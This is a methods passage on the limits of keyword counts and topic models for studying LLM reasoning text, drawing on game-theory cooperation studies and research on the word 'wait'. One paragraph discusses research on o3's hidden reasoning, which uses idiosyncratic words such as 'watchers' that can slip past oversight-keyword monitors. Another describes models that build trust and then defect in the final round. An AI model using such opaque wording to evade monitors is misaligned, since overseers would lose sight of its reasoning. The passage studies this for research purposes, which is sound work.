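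As validation, Liu and colleagues point out that the ratio falls when the visible history grows from 2 to 80 rounds. They want to use the ratio to explain this pattern, so the pattern can't also serve as evidence that the ratio is a valid measure. Comparing the ratio with readers' judgements of the same texts would be a real test.

They also counted words from a second pair of lists, one for "paranoia" ("betray", "defect", "careful") and one for cooperation ("trust", "mutual", "fair"), and reported each list's rate per 1,000 words.

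| Model | Paranoia words, 2 rounds visible | Paranoia words, 80 rounds | Cooperation words, 2 rounds | Cooperation words, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |

Paranoia words hardly change in frequency, while cooperation words become rarer in every model, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. These rates are more informative than a ratio, because a reader who saw only the rising share of paranoia words might conclude that the models had become more suspicious. Liu and colleagues conclude that cooperative language fades, which fits the rates better.

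The same results show how much the method of averaging matters. For Mistral-7B with two rounds visible, the rates imply that paranoia words make up 9.9 / (9.9 + 16.8) = 37% of all matches, but the published paranoia ratio is 0.524. Liu and colleagues probably calculated a ratio for each game or text and averaged those, which gives a text with two matches as much weight as one with fifty. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the second puts paranoia words in the majority.

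### What the interventions add

To test whether forward-looking reasoning affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 texts from the public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a common pot. They used texts that an LLM judge had rated strongly forward-looking and that contained more forward-looking than history-following terms. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game. It also rose in three games not used in training, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

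The effect is large, but its cause is less clear. Liu and colleagues did not select texts by the action chosen, yet 98% of the texts that passed their filter for forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. They acknowledge that the design "reduces, but does not eliminate" the possibility that the model learned which action to pick. The rules in their appendix label the cooperative action A0 in three of the four games, including the training game, although the main text gives different labels for the prisoner's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma is therefore the most informative test, because its cooperative action is A3 and A0 is the least cooperative choice. Cooperation rose there too, although 12% to 25% of the runs still collapsed into defection at some history lengths.

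So the model probably learned more than a label, but it may have learned to cooperate in general and to write the sort of text that goes with cooperating. Training a second copy on cooperative texts with few forward-looking words would help separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model's words and choices have a common cause. In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in 97.4% of its choices, compared with 6.9% when given the real history. The history shown to the model strongly affects its choices, and very likely its words too. The two would then be correlated even if the words had no influence on the choices.

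Models can also cooperate without written reasoning. When prompted to output only its action, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of its trust game choices with the real 80-round history. For Gemma-3-12B, though, written reasoning raised cooperation in the public goods game from 0% to 53% of its choices.

### Mixed strategies in words and in play

Foster's experiment uses a concept that has a clear counterpart in behaviour. Two players, Row and Column, choose between two actions at the same time. Row wins more by matching and Column by mismatching, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player. The solution is a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Foster multiplied one of Row's prizes for playing "Top" by a factor k. A larger prize makes Top more tempting, but in equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching strategy, Row still plays Top half the time.

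The table covers Row's choices at k = 4 and a base prize of $100. Foster searched the full trace for the first three models, and the provider's summary plus the visible reply for the commercial models.

| Model | Text contains "mixed strategy" | Text mentions a coin, a die or a flip | Chose Top (equilibrium: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 32.7% | 99.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 95.4% | 38.1% | 95.6% |
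| Qwen3.8 27B | 93.1% | 29.8% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 5% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85% | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 0% | 96% |

Gemma wrote about mixed strategies in 479 of 480 replies and chose Top in 479 of 480. Luna's text rarely mentions mixed strategies, but Luna played almost the same way. A researcher who treated these mentions as evidence of mixing would rank Gemma far above Luna, although neither model mixes. OpenAI's summariser may also account for part of the difference in wording.

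A single reply can't show whether a model randomizes, because even a player who flips a coin ends up with one action. Foster therefore collected 40 replies from each open-weight model to each version of the prompt. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma gave the same answer all 40 times in 65 of 72 versions.

Foster warns that the keyword codes "measure mentions rather than use", and the 68 replies Foster read in full show the difference. In all 16 Gemma replies and all 12 Qwen replies, the model works out the equilibrium correctly and then argues for one action. In one reply, Gemma writes that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continues "But since I have to pick one", and picks Top. Claude Haiku came closest to the equilibrium frequencies as Column, but not by randomising. In the 20 replies Foster read, it either chose the action with the larger equilibrium probability or broke the tie by looking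 at the players' combined earnings.

The code for combined earnings shows how much a loose pattern can overcount. It matches any use of "combined", "joint" or "total", and "total" has many other uses in a text full of sums. The code matched 97.7% of Qwen's replies as Column at k = 4 and 97.5% at k = 8. Foster read six of Qwen's replies from these two conditions, and none gave combined earnings as the reason for its choice. Six is a small sample, but if more than about 39% of replies had given that reason, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in six.

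Qwen's choices also contradict its use of the word "arbitrary". At k = 2, where the game is symmetric, 98.5% of Qwen's replies as Row contain some form of the word. But over all three prize levels, Qwen chose whichever action the prompt listed first in 1,432 of 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted nearly every choice.

Foster's other task leaves out the opponent and tells the model to choose one letter with a given probability. Every Nemotron reply mentions a random device or a random draw, and 82.2% state the outcome of an imagined one, in phrases like "the number is 7". But when the two probabilities were unequal, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in only 46 of 3,840 replies, where true randomising would give about 666. Gemma wrote down imagined outcomes in 64.5% of its replies and never chose the less likely letter. When Foster gave the models a real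 random number generator, Nemotron chose the less likely letter 667 times and Gemma 663 times. The text of an imagined draw looks like randomising, and even a more refined dictionary would count it as such, whereas a log of calls to the generator records the actual draws.

Foster chose both the keyword patterns and the categories for reading after seeing the data, so the patterns suit these replies and may do worse on others. Foster may also have noticed striking phrases more readily than dull ones. For the Column reading sample, Foster drew equal numbers of Left and Right choices from Gemma and Haiku to compare the reasons behind them, so the sample does not show how common each reason is overall.

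These weaknesses matter little for Foster's main use of the codes. The high counts for Gemma and Qwen make it implausible that these models fail to mix because the idea never comes up. The fault must lie in a later step, and the replies Foster read suggest which one.

### Fairness, trust and reputation across providers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared many more models. Its 25 models, from seven developers, played 38 games and produced 545,691 texts. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls the texts reasoning traces, but they are the visible responses the models gave in each round. To compare wording, the study counted how often 24 strategic terms appeared per 1,000 words.

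Anthropic's models used "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other providers' models. The leading Claude models still cooperate in more than half of their final-round choices, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Affonso suggests that this may be because they value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that the study's design cannot rule out that they are not inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

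The words give little basis for choosing between these readings. A model that cooperates with a cooperative opponent is in a mutually beneficial situation and may only be describing it. Differences within the Claude family also count against a close link between wording and behaviour. Affonso compared the texts' overall vocabulary using TF-IDF and found that it was very similar across the Claude models, from the small Haiku models to Opus. But the Haiku models cooperated in 39% to 40% of their choices and the larger ones in 69% to 72%.

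The counts may also differ between models because the models faced different opponents. Nine of the leading models, four of them Claude models, played only against fixed strategies such as "always defect", while the other 16 also played against each other. Different opponents produce different game histories, which give the models different things to write about. Affonso also notes that the nine models played each combination of game and opponent only once, which makes the figures for individual models less precise.

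In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in over 54% of its choices in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. The Gemini 3 family's vocabulary also changed in the tenth round, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Affonso takes this as evidence that the models build trust in order to exploit it at the end.

The count does track behavior here, because the wording changes when the recorded choices change. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so the models supplied the word "defect" themselves. But a model that explains why it is defecting will use that word whatever its motive. A player who cooperates only while defection could be punished, without planning a betrayal, would write about reputation until round nine and defect in round ten, just as a player who had planned one would. A plan to defect at the end, written in an early round,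 would be better evidence, and finding one requires reading the texts.

### Sentences that a dictionary misreads

The following sentences are invented, and each one defeats a dictionary in a different way.

| Problem | Sentence | What the dictionary records |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A mixed strategy is pointless here, so I'll take Top." | One mention of a mixed strategy |
| A word from the prompt | "For my long-term objective, A1 is best." | One forward-looking term |
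| A concept without its name | "If I undercut them now, they'll undercut me tomorrow." | Nothing |
| A word with two senses | "We consistently pick A0, a pattern worth keeping." | Two history-following terms |
| A sense of the model's own | "Watchers might object, so disclaim." | Nothing, or the wrong concept |

Keyword dictionaries can miscount negated sentences. Liu and colleagues include "cannot trust" in their history-following list, but their cooperation list contains plain "trust", so "I cannot trust Player 2" counts as evidence of both defensive and cooperative thinking. Excluding matches that closely follow "not" or "cannot" helps with such sentences, but not with phrasings like "pointless" or "would only work if".

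The phrase "long-term objective" comes from the prompt that Liu and colleagues gave to every model, which also uses "future" twice. A model that tends to restate its instructions will therefore match more forward-looking keywords, even if it then defects.

The hardest error to notice is a missed concept that the text expresses without naming, because there is no match to inspect. The sentence about undercutting shows reasoning one step ahead but contains no entry from the forward-looking list. The phrase "in the long run" contains no entry either, although Liu and colleagues' own prompt uses it. Models trained on a lot of game theory, or that write in a textbook style, will seem to think more strategically than models that make the same argument in plain words.

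In the sentence about a pattern worth keeping, "consistently" and "pattern" describe stable cooperation, but they are on the list as signs of a retreat into past grievances. The cooperation list has similar entries, such as "optimal", so "defection is optimal" counts as containing one cooperation word.

The last sentence imitates a problem found in OpenAI's o3. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that o3's raw reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see, uses familiar English words in unfamiliar ways, among them "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers". A dictionary of words about oversight ("monitor", "evaluator", "supervisor") will miss "watchers" if o3 uses it for whoever is monitoring the model, and a dictionary of words about doubt will wrongly count "illusions" if o3's use of it has little to do with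 false perceptions.

A better thesaurus doesn't help when a model uses a word in a sense that no thesaurus lists. The researcher has to infer the sense from many passages, then check it against passages that weren't used to infer it. The word may have no stable sense at all. A keyword dictionary that works on one model's text may also fail on o3's, even though both write in English, which makes comparisons between models especially risky.

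These errors would be fairly harmless if they affected all models equally. Two quantities describe them. Precision, P, is the share of matches that are genuine instances of the concept. Recall, R, is the share of genuine instances that the dictionary finds. If the concept truly occurs t times per 1,000 words, the dictionary reports

m = t × R / P

matches per 1,000 words. For two models A and B,

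m_A / m_B = (t_A / t_B) × (R_A / R_B) × (P_B / P_A).

Suppose both models plan ahead 10 times per 1,000 words, and the dictionary's precision is 0.8 for both. Model A uses the standard terms, so recall is 0.8, while model B writes more plainly and recall is 0.4. The dictionary then produces 10 matches per 1,000 words for A and 5 for B, a twofold difference that comes entirely from vocabulary. Analyzing more text would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

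### When a dictionary is still informative

A count is stronger evidence if the researcher fixed the dictionary before seeing the texts it will score. But looking at some texts first helps, since few people would guess that "arbitrary" or "watchers" matters. The researcher can do both by splitting the corpus, as in a search for distinctive words. Foster, for instance, could have chosen the patterns using replies with a $10 prize and then counted matches in replies with a $100 prize. If the counts will be used alongside a recorded choice, the dictionary should leave out words that merely name that choice, such as "continue cooperating" in a study of cooperation.

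The next step is to read a random sample of each model's matches in context and estimate precision separately for each model, because a difference in precision would distort the comparison. If 80 of 100 matches are genuine, the 95% interval for precision is about 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to support a twofold difference between models but not a 10% difference. Estimating recall also requires reading texts without matches, which researchers are more likely to skip.

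Researchers should then compare the counts with what the models did. All three studies have recorded choices, which is their main strength. The comparison is most useful when the situation stays the same. For instance, Liu and colleagues could take texts that one model wrote after identical histories and check whether those with more forward-looking words ended in cooperation more often. This would remove the influence of the history, which their comparison of averages cannot do.

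Narrow dictionaries tend to be more reliable than broad ones. One of Foster's codes searches only for "Goeree" and "Holt", the economists whose 2001 experiment supplied the game. The prompt doesn't mention them, and the names have few other uses. They occur in 42% of Gemini's replies as Row at k = 4 and in almost none from the other models. This is good evidence that Gemini's text often links the task to the published experiment, but the other models may have recognised the game without naming anyone. The names don't predict the choice either. Of the two Gemini replies in Foster's reading sample that include them, Gemini chose Top in one and Bottom in the other.

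## The word "wait" as a test of what a count means

A dictionary used for word counts can contain a single word, such as "wait". In a mathematics solution, "wait" has few uses besides signaling a correction, and when a reasoning model writes "Wait, is that correct?", most readers will assume it is correcting itself. Researchers call "wait", "hmm" and similar words revision markers because they often appear where a model starts to reconsider. Researchers have used counts of these words as evidence for the broad claim that reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves.

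### Ten words and an "aha moment"

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, was trained with zero-RL, which means applying reinforcement learning to a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers reported an "aha moment" during this training, when the model seemed to learn to re-evaluate its own steps.

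*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) reports the word counts in its supplement. Three experts each came up with reflective words, then combined them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over roughly 10,000 training steps. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

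Both curves show raw counts. If the solutions also became five to seven times longer, words used at a constant rate would produce the curve for all ten words. Length explains the curve for "wait" less well, because that count went from almost nothing to sudden spikes. But "wait" is probably a small part of the total, since the axis goes up to 14,000 on the chart for all ten words and only to 1,400 on the chart for "wait". Words like "but" and "check" have many uses that involve no second thoughts.

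The same supplement also contains another explanation, which is that R1-Zero may have learned to use "wait" from its base model's training data. The supplement says that this data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". We can't tell from the curves whether this explanation is right, because they start when reinforcement learning starts.

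### Following one word through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues looked for the origin of "wait" in models whose developers had also released earlier versions. They mapped 120 endpoints (released or final models) and also examined checkpoints, the versions developers save during training. Each model solved problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, usually two to eight times each.

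They borrowed their measures from historical linguistics, which studies how ordinary words turn into grammatical markers. The standard example is "going to", which once described only movement and now also marks the future. All four kinds of measure need nothing but the model's output:

- Frequency is the number of occurrences per 1,000 tokens, in any spelling.
- Position is the share of occurrences that open a sentence.
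- Form covers how the word looks and what it attaches to, such as the share written exactly "Wait," with a capital and a comma, the share that continue a chain like "Wait, wait", and the length of the sentences it opens.
- Usage compares the contexts of the word at a checkpoint with its contexts in the base model. A program turns each occurrence into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar uses near each other), groups these into clusters, and measures how far the mix of clusters has moved.

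Kou and colleagues treat a model as lacking the word "wait" if it writes it less than once per 20,000 tokens. A zero-RL run counts against their claim if the base model is below this threshold, the trained model is at or above it, and the 95% intervals of the two rates don't overlap. They fixed this rule before evaluating the models that other groups had released. They later also required their own tests to reproduce at least half of a released model's published accuracy, with fewer than 20% of responses cut off. This added condition makes little difference, since 17 of 18 runs support the claim with it and 22 of 23 do without it.

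### Where "wait" comes from

| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that has the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

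Across the 18 zero-RL runs, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Some of its gain came from learning to handle an unfamiliar prompt format, since its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores 35.8% or 50.4% with other prompt templates. Measured from 50.4%, the gain is still 41 points.

The clearest comparison is with other models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek made one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by fine-tuning on R1's traces, a process known as distillation. It solves 89.5% of the problems, about as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero, which has the same base. But it writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a thousand times as often as Open-Reasoner-Zero. The obvious difference is that its training data contained the word.

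The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its OLMo-3 model from before the base model was finished, and these show when "wait" became common in its output. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage with a more selective mix of data that included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. Accuracy on the problems rose from 0.1% to 35.7% in the same stage. Kou and colleagues can link the increase in "wait" to this stage, but not to particular training examples.

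A panel of annotators read 27 occurrences of "wait" from before mid-training and 27 from after it, and judged 2 of the earlier ones and 15 of the later ones to be reflective. Premise 2, that the counted word stands for the act in question, is therefore doubtful for the earlier checkpoint, even with a dictionary of one word.

Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces usually pick up the word "wait", but this group has an exception too. NVIDIA trained OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B on R1's traces, yet it mostly opens its reconsiderations with "but" and "perhaps", and writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. That rate is above 0.05, but Kou and colleagues apply a stricter threshold of 0.5 to fine-tuned models.

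### The run that acquired the word

General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model built on Qwen3-4B, is the one run that contradicts the pattern. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The rate varied from 0.14 to 0.37 with the sampling settings but never fell below the threshold.

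Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in this base model because Qwen's developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining. This is plausible but hard to test, because the same explanation could be given for any base model that acquires the word, and nobody outside the company can check whether the data included reasoning traces. Two similar runs did not acquire it. The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B ended at 0.04, and Kou and colleagues' own training of Qwen3-4B ended at 0.03 after briefly reaching 0.08.

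One exception in 18 runs rules out "never". If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the share of such runs that acquire the word would be 0.1% to 27%. They are less informative than independent runs because they share nine base models from three families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral).

A model that never writes "wait" may still reconsider. Kou and colleagues searched three of their own zero-RL runs for other markers at the start of sentences, such as "hmm" and "hold on", and found almost only "however". The total count for DeepSeek's ten-word list includes "however", so it could rise in models that never write "wait".

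### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

The usual algorithm for this training, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), helps explain why the starting rate matters. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. Each solution's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the solution gets the same credit. A word that tends to occur in successful solutions therefore becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to them, but a word the model never writes gets no credit.

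OLMo-3 already used "wait" before reinforcement learning began. In its RL-Zero version, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. A researcher who started counting at the first step of this run could easily have reported another aha moment. The combined rate of DeepSeek's ten words rose from 13.7 to 25.8, and "wait" alone accounts for about 60% of that increase.

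The word's form changed as well. About 89% of occurrences opened a sentence both before and after, but the share written exactly "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and the sentences it opened shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. Chains like "Wait, wait" became more common, but counting each chain once only reduces the increase from 2.5-fold to about 2.3-fold.

One problem shows how the use of "wait" changed. The base model solved it in 2,162 tokens and wrote "wait" 10 times, a middle checkpoint solved it in 2,022 tokens with 16 uses, and the last checkpoint solved it in 2,764 tokens with 36. The base model wrote "Wait, that can't be right." The last checkpoint wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a value that was already correct but is counted the same as a genuine doubt.

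The rise also depended on choices that have little to do with reasoning:

- With the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is) at 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 13 tokens. The base stayed near 5. With this setting, 29% of the final model's responses hit the length limit, so some may have been stuck in loops.
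- On MMLU-Pro, a test that Kou and colleagues ran with five worked examples in the prompt, the rate only went from 0.03 to 0.22.
- A different training recipe from the same base did not multiply the word. After 400 steps, Kou and colleagues' own version of GRPO had reduced the rate to 0.81 times the base's, while the released run was at 1.58 times.

Kou and colleagues also trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent, but after 400 steps it did not appear at all in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

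Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so reinforcement learning favoured short solutions, which could explain the loss of "wait". Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The word again all but disappeared, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. When they planted "Next," instead, only 12% of it remained after reinforcement learning, so some of the loss may affect any artificially planted opener. The experiment still shows that a model can become much more accurate while it loses the word.

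### Is R1-Zero a second exception?

R1-Zero does not fit the pattern neatly. If "wait" was nearly absent at the start of its training and then spiked, R1-Zero resembles General-Reasoner more than the 17 runs where the word stayed absent. DeepSeek's chart has no denominator, so we can't tell whether the starting rate was 0.001 per 1,000 tokens or 0.1. A rate of 0.1 would mean the base model already used the word.

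Kou and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. Their own zero-RL runs lasted 400 steps, and R1-Zero hardly used "wait" before step 4,000. Steps are not directly comparable between training runs, but a short run could end before such a late word appears. The study makes inheritance the more likely explanation for R1-Zero, especially since its base model had seen reasoning traces, but it does not test R1-Zero itself.

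### The injected-error test

None of this shows whether "wait" means anything when a model writes it. Kou and colleagues therefore tested whether the word responds to mistakes.

1. They take the first steps of a correct solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error in it.
2. The model continues both versions.
3. A program records whether a revision marker appears within the next two sentences.
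4. The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker when there was an error. The false-alarm rate is the share with a marker when there was none.

Neither rate is enough alone. A model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a perfect hit rate and tell the reader nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, combines the two rates into two separate quantities:

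d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates wrong steps from correct ones, and is 0 if it doesn't separate them. The criterion, c, is higher the more sparingly the model writes the marker, and is negative if the model writes it freely.

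At the last checkpoint of OLMo-3 RL-Zero, "wait" followed 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without one. Since z(0.737) = 0.63 and z(0.254) = −0.66, d′ is 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29, and c is −½ × (0.63 − 0.66), or about 0.01. For the base model, the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%, which give a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.46. Reinforcement learning raised d′, making "wait" a better sign of an error, and lowered c, making the model more ready to write the word.

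| Model | Marker | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | "wait" only | 0.77 | 1.29 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | any revision marker | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | any revision marker | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | any revision marker | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The two Think models had already been fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning changed them much less. The word "wait" does not mark a fixed amount of doubt, because it signals different things in different versions of the same model.

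Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite for RL-Zero. They expected "wait" to lose its meaning through overuse, as grammatical markers often do, with false alarms rising while sensitivity stayed flat. The result is more credible because they report that this prediction and several others failed.

The test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice, since those steps were plausible enough for it to write. A marker within two sentences also doesn't show that the model fixed the error. Kou and colleagues tried to measure revisions, but the ratings from one of their two LLM judges showed the opposite trend to the human annotations. They also inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see whether the word itself prompts a revision, but the result was inconclusive because their measures of revision failed validation.

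### "Rethink" and "recall"

A model can write "wait" after a correct answer as well as after an error. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) separate uses of the word by when they occur. They cut a trace off at many points, ask the model for its answer each time, and record the probability it assigns to the correct one. This probability often rises suddenly. They call a "wait" before the largest rise "rethink" and one after it "recall". A typical rethink is "Wait, but in this case ...", while a recall might begin "Wait, but let me double-check ...".

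These names describe when a "wait" occurs more than what it does. Nobody read each occurrence to check its function, and a "wait" before the jump may not have contributed to it. The distinction is still useful because two models can use "wait" at the same rate but with very different mixtures of the two kinds.

Hwang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which has the same base but was trained on only about 1,000 traces by R1. Before a jump, meaning a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the correct answer, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the distilled model. But a "wait" from the distilled model was about four times as likely to precede such a jump. So s1.1 seems to have copied the word more successfully than whatever usually goes with it.

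They also compared the average probability of each word at the start of a new paragraph in correct and incorrect traces. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones, while "Therefore" averaged 4.1% and 1.6%. Harder problems probably cause both more hesitation and more failures. Averages over all problems cannot separate the effect of difficulty from any effect of "Wait" itself, so they do not show that the word causes errors. In QwQ-32B, another model built on Qwen2.5-32B, "Alternatively" was the word most strongly associated with wrong answers, and "Wait" was not among the top five. A rule like "more 'wait' means a wrong answer" might therefore fail on a closely related model.

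Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, so it can't show whether a model depends on the word "wait". To find that out, a researcher has to remove the word and see what changes.

### Banning the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, did this while the models were generating text. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it chooses one. Their method, NoWait, sets the scores of the tokens for 17 words, in all their spellings, so low that the model practically never picks them. The words include "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check", "again" and "maybe". The table shows accuracy on three US mathematics competitions, without and with NoWait.

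| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −16% to −31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% to −29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −13% to −16% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the traces became noticeably shorter. An AIME set has only 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues ran each five times, so a two-point difference in accuracy is three attempts out of 150. The small gains and losses are mostly noise, and the important result is that accuracy never fell by much.

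The models still checked their work under the ban. In one solution that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and verified its answer in both equations. A count of "wait" in this text would be zero. The solution written without the ban derived essentially the same algebra five times.

The ban reduced accuracy more in smaller models. Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, which were trained by distillation, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on these words, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning. They may be right, but the distilled models in this comparison are also the smaller ones, so size could explain some of the difference. The ban also reduced accuracy on some tasks with images. On one test, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, and its responses became 60% shorter.

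Hwang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but suppressing the words associated with incorrect answers lowered average accuracy over three tests, from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. The two studies banned different words, which may explain why their results for QwQ seem to disagree. Hwang and colleagues' list for QwQ does not include "Wait", but it does include "The", "In" and "If", and suppressing "If" would be expected to hurt reasoning.

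Each study banned a whole group of words, so neither isolates the effect of "wait". But they show that some models can solve hard problems without it, so how often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of how much its success depends on reconsidering.

### What the rate is good for

"Wait" is most useful for finding likely errors within one model. Suppose one step in ten contains an error of the kind that Kou and colleagues injected. With the rates from the last RL-Zero checkpoint, Bayes' rule gives a step followed by "wait" a 24% chance of being wrong, compared with 3.8% for a step without one. Someone who has time to check only a few steps should start with those followed by "wait", which are about six times as likely to contain an error, though most of them will be correct. For the base model, the figures are 21% and 6.8%, so the word is less useful there. A monitor that relies on it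 has to be recalibrated whenever the model changes.

Differences between models in how often they write "wait" are better evidence of training history and style than of ability. Qwen3.8-27B solves 96.4% of the MATH-500 problems and writes "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, while OLMo-3 RL-Zero solves 84.9% and writes it more than 12 times per 1,000 tokens. A rate of 3 or more is good evidence that a model learned from reasoning traces at some stage, since none of the 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word ended above 0.29. A low rate is weaker evidence that a model did not learn from such traces, as the Nemotron model shows.

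A rising rate of "wait" cannot show that reinforcement learning created a model's reasoning, because the rate can rise in the same way when the base model already writes the word. Reinforcement learning can still add something to a model that inherited the word. Accuracy rose substantially in the runs without "wait", and in OLMo-3 the inherited word became better at signalling errors. To test whether R1-Zero learned to correct itself, a researcher would need its base model's rate under the same prompt and a measure of correction that doesn't depend on any word. The injected-error test could provide that measure if it recorded whether the model went on to reach the right value.

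## Topic models and what their topics capture

A keyword dictionary finds only the words that its compiler thought of. A topic model groups words or texts automatically, and the researcher then decides what each group is about. This is useful for reasoning text, whose vocabulary few people can predict. But because the researcher no longer chooses the concept, premise 2, that the counted topic stands for the act in question, is harder to defend. A topic may reflect a way of reasoning, or only the kind of problem that the language model had to solve.

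### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced the classic topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in a 2003 paper of that name. LDA treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. It assumes that the corpus arose as follows:

1. For each topic, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
2. For each text, draw the proportions of the topics, such as 70% of one and 30% of another.
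3. For each position in the text, draw a topic according to these proportions, then draw a word from that topic.

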